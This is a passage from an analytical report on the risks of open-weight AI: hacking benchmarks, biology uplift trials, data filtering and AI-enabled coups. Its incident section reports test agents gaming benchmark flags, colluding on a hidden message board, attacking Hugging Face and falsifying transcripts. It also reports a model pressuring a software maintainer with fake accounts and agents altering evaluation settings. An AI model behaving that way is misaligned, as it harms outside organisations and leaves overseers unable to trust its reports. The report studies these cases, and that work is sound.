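A small criminal group can afford that. The result also complicates the case for a head start. The more flaws defenders find in open-source software, the more fixes they publish, and attackers can use each fix to learn how to exploit the flaw until the update reaches users. Developers can reduce this danger by delivering updates sooner after publishing the fix, but their speed depends more on testing and release schedules than on who has the best model.

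### How the evaluators tested GLM-5.3

Every evaluator had some stake in the result. Anthropic sells closed models and had withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, so evidence that GLM-5.3 was dangerous supported that decision, though it also publicized a competitor's model. Z.ai wanted customers and published its own scores in the GLM-5.3 model card. CAISI is a government body that compares Chinese models with American ones, and US policymakers were debating that year whether to restrict Chinese models.

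Two other evaluators reported in late October. The findings of Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body, appear in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The results of Irregular, an AI security research company, appear in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular's field grows when people worry about AI security.

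| Evaluator | What it tested | Result for GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview, 6%; GLM-5.2, zero |
| Z.ai | Exploitation benchmarks | More than twice GLM-5.2's score | Well behind the newer Claude Mythos 5 |
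| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Developing exploits | More than twice GLM-5.2's ability | None with closed models |
| Irregular | 13 attacks with several stages | Completed 3 at least once | Its best result for an open model |

In an assessment published on 17 September and quoted by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The evaluators therefore agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance on earlier open models, though Z.ai and Anthropic wanted readers to draw opposite conclusions from that advance.

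GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts on the Chrome test and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time by chance, so the test can't show which is better. The percentage also doesn't show how many different flaws a model can exploit, which an attacker would care about. The benchmark contains 41 flaws, so 410 attempts would be ten at each. GLM-5.3's 50 successes could come from five flaws that it exploited every time, or from all 41 about once each.

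On the second test, GLM-5.2 had no successes and GLM-5.3 had four, a rate of 4%. Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, the point at which a model starts producing complete attacks. The difference could be luck, because if the two models were equally good, all four successes would still come from the same model about one time in eight. But Mythos Preview had six successes and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had none, so the newer models together had ten and the older ones zero, which is much harder to attribute to luck. Anthropic's threshold is far below the catastrophe threshold, because people can recover from a hijacked browser.

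In its figure of three in 13, Irregular counted a scenario as completed if the model succeeded even once. That is a sensible measure for an attacker who can keep trying without being caught, but it overstates how reliably the model would succeed on a guarded network. In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, so someone running it as an agent could do damage they didn't intend.

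Time limits vary between tests too. On ExploitGym, one of its benchmarks, Z.ai adjusted the limit to account for how fast each model produces text, according to the article on the weights and licence. This gives a fairer comparison of skill, but the actual number of hours an attacker takes matters to a defender racing to repair a flaw.

CAISI tests American models with their safeguards off to measure the most they can do, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. The simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in Anthropic's tests failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A criminal may therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a closed model with a higher score.

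### How far behind the open models are

The UK institute's study, published in July, measured the frontier lag in hacking with two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically educated beginner to ones that normally require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a group of simulated networks. In one, called The Last Ones, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

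On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.6 for eleven steps, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

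*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability. Epoch AI had earlier compared open and closed models on a separate index of general ability. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka also compared their general ability in December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

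| Source | Ability measured | Best open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated attacks on networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

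Part of the difference comes from which abilities were measured, because open models have been closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. Kimi K3 is an extreme case. It came close to the best American systems overall, but when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it in July on the same 41 Chrome flaws, it produced no complete exploits, while the best closed models averaged 20.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones also depend on when the lag is measured. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the two are equally good at building exploits, an open model took that long to catch up. But by 16 October, when Lee and Barry published their estimate, Mythos Preview was more than six months old. Suppose that every four months someone publishes an open model matching the closed frontier of four months earlier. The lag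 would be four months on the day of each release and grow to almost eight just before the next, so two careful studies could report either number.

Raschka's three-month estimate compares open models with the best closed models available to the public. The leading companies keep stronger models to themselves, and open models are more than three months behind those. Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. If everyone obeyed a ban on Chinese weights, the lag in general ability would therefore roughly double, but criminals have no reason to obey it.

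The lag may be even longer for a small actor with ordinary hardware. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year. A gang with one gaming computer could be a year behind, while a gang that rents a cluster is only months behind, even though both can download the same models.

### What "weaker" meant in practice

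In July, Kimi K3, the best open model the British and American institutes had tested, could not complete a Chrome exploit for any of 41 flaws. Four weeks after Kimi K3 came out, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which could complete one in about one attempt in eight. If the test conditions were comparable, a model as good as GLM-5.3 would have had at most a 0.5% chance of failing on all 41 flaws. The conditions may have differed somewhat, because Anthropic's and the institutes' scores for closed models are also far apart. Even so, users of open-weight models gained a new ability while remaining months behind the leaders, as in the earlier numerical example.

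This was hard to predict from partial scores. On the same benchmark, which also gives credit for intermediate steps, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Attackers get most of the value from the last step, running code of their choice on the victim's machine, so scores that look like moderate progress can mean little practical gain. The UK institute had cautioned in July that its estimate of the lag couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 repeated at least part of that jump within weeks.

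According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. Z.ai hadn't expected the jump in hacking ability, so a developer can misjudge what it is about to release. Further training may also make a model that people have already downloaded much more dangerous. Few small actors could afford training on Z.ai's scale, but a state could, starting from weights it already had.

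A weaker model's low price can partly make up for its weakness. The UK institute estimated that a full run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. Repetition doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, and on a defended network the attempts would set off alarms long before the 71st. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3's one complete success in ten attempts shows only that it can attack small, poorly protected networks.

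Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that being behind the frontier hardly matters to criminals, because no single difficult task limits most of their work. They break into networks, stay hidden, move between machines and extort money, and a moderately good agent that runs privately could help with each stage. On this view, a lack of supervision helps a criminal more than several extra months of capability would. Lawfare reaches a policy conclusion much like Narayanan and Kapoor's, that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, because keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". That may be right about hacking in the long run, but, as Toner argues, defenders can still use the time before such models are everywhere.

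### Attacks seen so far

In June, before GLM-5.3, the AI-made exploits that had turned up in real attacks "just [weren't] that good", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, wrote in October that he saw little public evidence of serious attacks after GLM-5.3 had been out for a month.

The more alarming reports concern states. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen, a contractor, urges the American government to invest in AI for both attack and defence. The report doesn't name the model used. The attackers can't have downloaded GLM-5.3, because Z.ai published the weights only on 25 August, but they could have used an older open model,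 a hosted one or a private one. The case is therefore evidence that states use AI to attack, but not that diffusion helped them.

Lambert's observation is evidence against the prediction of an immediate flood. It is much weaker evidence against a modest increase, because the public learns of an attack long before it learns which tools the attackers used, if it ever does. Suppose that criminals carried out five serious attacks with GLM-5.3 in its first month, and that investigators had a 10% chance of publicly tracing each one to the model within that time. There would be a 59% chance that none of the attacks had been publicly traced to the model. With 30 such attacks, that chance would be only 4%.

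Misuse of hosted models is also easier to see. In 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. Anthropic had records of the campaign because the attackers used its service. No company has comparable records for a downloaded model. Counting public cases will therefore make closed models look more abused than open ones, even if the reverse is true.

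Attackers also need time. WannaCry came four weeks after the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue, but EternalBlue was a finished tool, and attackers using a model must first get it to produce one. If Saxe is right, the effect may never appear as a distinct kind of "AI attack", and ordinary gangs would instead work faster and hit more victims.

Broader measures would be more informative than a list of famous incidents. Chmura predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that organisations hadn't yet patched. Researchers can test this without knowing which model anyone used, by tracking the time between a fix's release and the first attack on the flaw, and the number of flaws attackers exploit each month. They need similar measures of the benefits, because nobody counts the attacks prevented when a small team repairs a flaw with GLM-5.3's help.

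### The cryptography findings of December

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They named no algorithms, kept their methods secret and restricted access to the findings. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, sooner than planned.

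The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's summary of a Financial Times report.

Control worked here roughly as its supporters hope. A few identifiable companies made a dangerous discovery, told a government and gave others a reason to prepare. The National Security Agency asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). If people running an open model had made the discovery, the agency might not have known whom to ask.

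Supporters of diffusion can cite the same facts as a reason for concern. Two companies and a few governments now know about weaknesses in systems that everyone else depends on. The agency asking for the pause previously kept the flaw behind EternalBlue to itself. The public has to trust these companies and governments to use their knowledge only for defence.

The weaknesses may not stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could, and others now know from the announcement that there is something to find. If open models were three to seven months behind in this kind of work, they would reach the same point between March and July 2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have finished protecting themselves. The gap could be longer, because those estimates compare open models with released ones, or because hacking and mathematics advance at different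 speeds. But many organisations will take longer than two AI companies to replace their cryptography. If the weaknesses affect encryption, replacing it won't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for disclosing such discoveries carefully without slowing the research. She thinks nobody can assume they will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If two American companies paused, others could still find the same weaknesses, while the people best placed to design replacements would know less about what had failed. Her position separates publishing an attack from reviewing its remedy in the open, which the argument over open weights often combines. Publishing the attack can wait until defenders have replaced the vulnerable algorithm, but many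 independent cryptographers need to examine the replacement, and they can't do that in secret.

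## Experiments on what AI adds to small groups in biology

Contagious disease is a harder test for diffusion than hacking is. People can rebuild a hacked network, usually within weeks, but vaccines take far longer to deliver than software updates. A disease also multiplies in its victims, so the harm doesn't depend on how much of it the attacker could make or afford. A small actor could therefore cross the catastrophe threshold without matching anyone else's money, staff or computing power. COVID-19 killed millions of people without crossing that threshold, since societies recovered, but nobody knows how much worse a deliberately designed disease could be.

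Whether open-weight models bring anyone closer to this point depends on their *uplift*, which is how much access to a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools.

### Testing people instead of models

A *benchmark* is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give to a model and score. An *uplift trial* tests how much AI helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group with AI or a group with only the ordinary internet, and give both groups the same task. Judges score the results without knowing who had AI, and the difference between the groups' scores is the estimated uplift. For safety, the volunteers work with harmless materials, answer questions on a screen or only write a plan.

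Two recent trials took place in laboratories. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the larger one at the non-profit Active Site (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues tested employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025).

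Three other experiments involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult questions and coding problems. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model by asking non-experts to plan an attack from the point of view of a fictional terrorist. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller planning exercise, which the company ran before publishing Beam, its first open-weight model, in November.

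| Trial | Participants | AI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading closed models of mid-2025 | 5.2% finished the main tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | OpenAI's o1 | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several closed models of 2025 | Over 17% of answers correct with AI, about 5% without |
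| Gupta and colleagues | 139 people with a little college biology | Unreleased Amazon model | No material improvement in biology |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Beam and Kimi K3 | Median score of zero with either model; nobody worked without AI |

### The largest laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues had volunteers spend eight weeks in a fully stocked laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. Half could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The three main tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the volunteers worked only with a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

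There were so few successes that AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it more than two and a half times (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.24 to 2.62). The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold effect but only weak evidence against a twofold one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

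AI did seem to help people get further. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got through. In a task on growing cells, 69% of the AI group finished, compared with 55% of the other group. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after they knew the main result, so it deserves less weight.

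Over the weeks, the volunteers with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

Five of the beginners working without AI, about one in 15, completed the main tasks in roughly 156 hours of laboratory time. This result is informative because experts had disagreed about how much a novice could do unaided, as one of the trial's authors notes in writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026). But the beginners didn't have to buy equipment, hide what they were doing or combine the steps into a complete project, so this is not the share of novices who could make a weapon.

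The Los Alamos pilot adds little to this. If AI made no difference, a result at least as favourable to AI would still occur about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, and the paper's totals after a second attempt don't add up.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the Active Site result before it came out. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, and the virologists among the forecasters expected 40%. The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result.

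The forecasters would raise that estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. That is an increase of 0.4 points over the original estimate. In the earlier invented example, diffusion could add at most 0.3 points a year and still be worthwhile. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is far below the catastrophe threshold. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the forecasters' estimate of the risk, which suggests they think other obstacles matter a great deal.

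### Why benchmarks look more alarming

AI helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored 41% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, compared with 10% for novices without AI and 31% for experts without AI. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison is less rigorous than Active Site's, because only the 47 people who did the coding and design problems were assigned to a group at random. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

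Models have improved since then. Reflection AI gave a 2026 version of the pathogen test to 13 open-weight models, which scored from 48% to 61%, compared with an expert reference score of 31%. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every AI agent tested outperformed the median expert on three digital biology tasks. One agent also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. Robots could eventually replace some of the hands-on skill that novices lack, though an attacker would need access to one.

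Users account for part of the gap between benchmarks and laboratory trials. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with AI never showed it a photograph of their work, and heavy users did no better than light users on the cell-growing task. People may learn to use AI better, and developers may train models to request the information they need, so this part of the gap could shrink even if the models get no better at biology.

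The novices in these trials may also not be the people who gain most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology could benefit more, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. METR also wants trials with teams of experts, but expects them to be much harder to run, because such teams are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the research is new.

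In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, both groups received the key research paper for a problem, and the people with AI scored 53% while those without it scored 58%. Much of AI's value on the other tests may therefore have come from helping people find and sort published information, which is only one part of a biological project.

Average results can also hide the users who matter most. In Reflection AI's trial, one of the ten people using Kimi K3 earned about 85% of that group's points, while eight scored zero. If a model enabled only one user in 1,000 to do something dangerous, a trial with 77 people in its AI group would have about a 7% chance of including such a person, but a million downloads could reach a thousand of them. Most of them probably wouldn't want to do harm.

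### How developers judged their own models

Anthropic's in-house trials in 2025 pointed to a larger effect than Active Site's. In these trials, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues report an improvement of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier trials of this kind for having as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help. Several companies added safeguards for the same reason that year, according to Bengio and colleagues.

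This caution is consistent with the Active Site result. A company asks whether it can rule out a dangerous effect, while a trial's main test checks whether the data demonstrate one. If the true uplift were about 1.5 times, a small trial would often be unable to demonstrate a dangerous effect or rule one out.

Amazon's test counted uplift as material only if AI improved both new and existing plans by at least a tenth of the scoring range, and both differences were statistically significant. The model met this standard for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Experts still judged that 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans contained expert-level instruction. Their lowest average estimate of the chance that such a plan would cause at least 100 casualties was 2.6%, though nobody could safely test this.

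Reflection AI used a weaker comparison. Beam had the highest score of the 13 open models on the pathogen test, but the company rated its biological risk as "Limited" because other open models were about as capable. The company's planning trial had no group without AI, so the trial doesn't support its conclusion that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material help. Comparing each new open model only with the previous ones also lets many small increases add up, as in the earlier numerical example.

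New models also come out faster than trials like this can test them. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the volunteers were working. METR would run such trials about twice a year and rely on benchmarks in between. It warns that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which no developer can do with published weights. The trial is also weak evidence about the models people can download now. On an earlier version of the pathogen test, closed models of 2025 averaged 41%, and all 13 open models tested in 2026 scored higher.

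### What past failures show

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that most bioterrorists are incompetent, but there are few cases to judge from. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich cult, spent years on biological weapons. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it used a vaccine strain, and there were no confirmed infections. The cult had more success with nerve gas, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

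In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had studied anthrax for many years at an army laboratory. He died by suicide in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one experienced scientist with a good laboratory did what a rich organisation had failed to do.

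Both cases suggest that the right skill was scarcer than money. Past incompetence is therefore reassuring only to the extent that AI can't supply the missing skill, and the record of failures doesn't show which skill that was. Suppose an attack has four independent stages, and AI can help only with those that depend on knowledge.

| | Chance of success at each stage without AI | Overall chance without AI | Stages that AI raises to 90% | Overall chance with AI |
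|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 0.8% | The first two | 7% |
| Group B | 1%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.7% | The first | 66% |

The two groups would have almost identical histories of failure, but AI would make one far more dangerous than the other. Aum's choice of strain looks like a mistake that a knowledgeable adviser could have caught. Its other problems, such as producing good material and spreading it effectively, may have been harder to solve.

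The trials suggest that real attackers would fall between these two groups, with large gains in knowledge and smaller ones in hands-on work. None of the trials tested an organisation like Aum, with years to work, plenty of money and some trained scientists. Neither historical case involved a disease that spreads from person to person, so the record is least informative about the kind of attack that could cross the catastrophe threshold.

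### Removing the knowledge before release

Developers could try to publish models that are good at everything except dangerous biology. A model learns most of its facts during *pretraining*, when it processes a very large collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from this text and trained several models on the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The resulting models scored much lower on topics that serve as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, and did about as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered text.

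The effect was also unusually hard to reverse. Users can often remove other safeguards from an open model with a few hundred steps of retraining, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Unlike a frontier lag, filtering could therefore keep open-weight users weak in absolute terms in one dangerous subject while letting them catch up with the leaders in everything else.

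A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the right document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the document could also read it without AI. But a novice may not understand it, and models are good at explaining difficult texts. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, blocked this use of documents. Every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the information.

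Undoing data filtering can be cheap even when it is hard. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if suitable text were available. The person doing it would also need some expertise in machine learning, but only one person has to succeed and post the altered model for others to use.

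Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that analyse proteins instead of language. Removing data on viruses did more damage to the larger models' abilities with viral proteins, and those abilities cost more to restore, though still only about $80 for the largest model. The same filtering would make a model less useful to people developing vaccines, so they would need another source of help. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive information in a separate database that only trusted users can access.

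Stronger methods may be possible. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out a subject and also actively suppressed it during pretraining. Undoing this took more than 20 times as much retraining text as undoing filtering alone. The study used ordinary medical writing as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and its models had about one billion parameters, compared with 501 billion for Beam. Twenty times $100 is $2,000, which a small group could afford, though both the cost and the strength of the protection might be greater in a much larger model.

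Filtering can't remove knowledge from models that people have already downloaded. Reflection AI filtered personal data and sexual content out of Beam's training text, and says it will add filtering for particular harms later. Thirteen open models already score above the expert reference on the pathogen test, so filtering the next one would deprive an attacker of little. Filtering would be more useful for dangerous knowledge that no published model has yet, provided that every developer able to publish a model with that knowledge filtered it out.

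## How well a few powerful developers have been controlled

When developers keep dangerous knowledge out of the models they publish, the unfiltered versions stay with a few companies. This makes the world safer only if somebody can control those companies and whoever controls them doesn't misuse that power. Events in 2026 tested both conditions.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

A coup normally needs many soldiers to obey the plotters and many officials to keep the country running afterwards, so it fails if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI better than top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking would remove this protection, even in established democracies. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and they describe three ways AI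 could make a coup possible.

One is *singular loyalty*. A government could gradually replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey a single person. Each step might look like ordinary modernisation, but the people who might have refused to carry out an unlawful order would be gone.

AI systems could also have *secret loyalties*. The head of an AI company, or an insider with enough access, could train a model that behaves normally in every test but serves that person once an army has installed it. AI already does much of the work of building new AI, so a tampered model might pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build without further human help.

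The remaining mechanism is *exclusive access*. The leaders of an AI project could keep its best model for themselves and use many copies of it to plan, persuade and hack, while anyone who might resist them would have nothing comparable.

Exclusive access is the mechanism that diffusion addresses most directly, and the one closest to Buterin's fear of leads that compound. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI can do AI research by itself, even a small lead keeps growing until the leader can easily disable every rival's defences. If so, diffusion may not be enough, because people with open-weight models a few months old would hardly slow the leader down.

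The doctrine depends on the leader being able to control such an AI. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use humans to keep those systems in check. The AI systems could therefore end up taking power from the plotters.

Davidson and colleagues propose remedies for both companies and governments. The last column of the table shows how far each remedy requires access to spread.

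| Remedy | Main target | Who needs access |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to refuse to help with coups, and put this in government contracts | Singular loyalty | Nobody new |
| Audit the model, its training data and its training code | Secret loyalties | Several independent auditors |
| Secure the weights and monitor how staff use the best models | Secret loyalties, exclusive access | Nobody new, apart from overseers |
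| Disclose what models can do and how the company uses its computing power | Exclusive access | Nobody new |
| Share the strongest capabilities with independent bodies | Exclusive access | Several organisations |
| Buy military AI from several suppliers | Singular and secret loyalties | Several developers |

None of these remedies needs published weights. Sharing the strongest capabilities comes closest to needing them, but a legislature or an auditor could use a hosted model. The company could cut off the legislature's access during a coup. To prevent this, a few independent institutions could hold their own copies, which would add a handful of new holders instead of the millions that publication would add.

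Publishing the weights would strengthen some of the other remedies and weaken others. Anyone could search a published model for secret loyalties, although an army might run a different version. Users could also remove the model's refusal to help with a coup. A president without an AI company could download the model and train it to obey the president alone.

Buying from several suppliers protects an army against a coup only if no single supplier's systems are enough to carry one out. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army uses three suppliers and that each independently has a 5% chance of having built a secret loyalty to its own chief into its systems. If a coup needs the systems of at least two suppliers, the chance that enough are compromised is 0.7%. If one supplier's systems are enough, the chance is 14%. For an army that buys everything from one company, it is 5%.

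### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks a test program and retrieves hidden data as proof that it succeeded. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But the agents all installed software through the same internal service, where each could see traces of the others' activity, and on 8 July one agent set up a message board there. METR reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

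About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve because of an error in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they found a method that worked for every task by working out how the benchmark generated its flags. They held back from using it because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI hadn't built that check.

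The agents then worked together on ways to fool the scorer. By 11 July, roughly 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The attack died down the next day after many of the agents' runs ended, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once.

The break-in involved two different problems, agents that ignored their instructions and a developer that nobody could supervise. OpenAI failed for days to notice or stop a public message board inside its own test, and no outsider could have noticed it. The agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, so a regulator that relies on a company's logs risks being misled.

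In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) blame the people in charge, who had reduced the models' safeguards and isolated the test poorly. They add that the models only followed their instructions. METR's evidence contradicts this, since some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. But Woodward and Rogoyski are right to stress containment, because an inspector can check whether a test environment is connected to the outside more easily than whether a model will behave.

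Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Some of these came from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to have their internal AI agents assessed.

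Public supervisors can lose control of a model too. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

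OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's defenders turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. This modestly supports diffusion, because the victim of an AI company's mistake had a tool that no American AI company could switch off.

### Who investigates a company that has failed

METR's inquiry was a good sign in some respects. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and its only payment to them was free use of its models, worth about $400,000. But only three people worked on site, for six days, and they had to leave most of the review of the very long transcripts to unreliable AI agents. OpenAI also chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

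METR also tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and acknowledges that this influenced some of its wording and redactions, though it stands by its findings. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wants investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, if necessary under a law that compels companies to grant it. Without such a law, a company with more to hide can decline to be investigated.

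Because of its limits, METR's inquiry did not cover an important later event. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This was a week after the attack on Hugging Face had died down.

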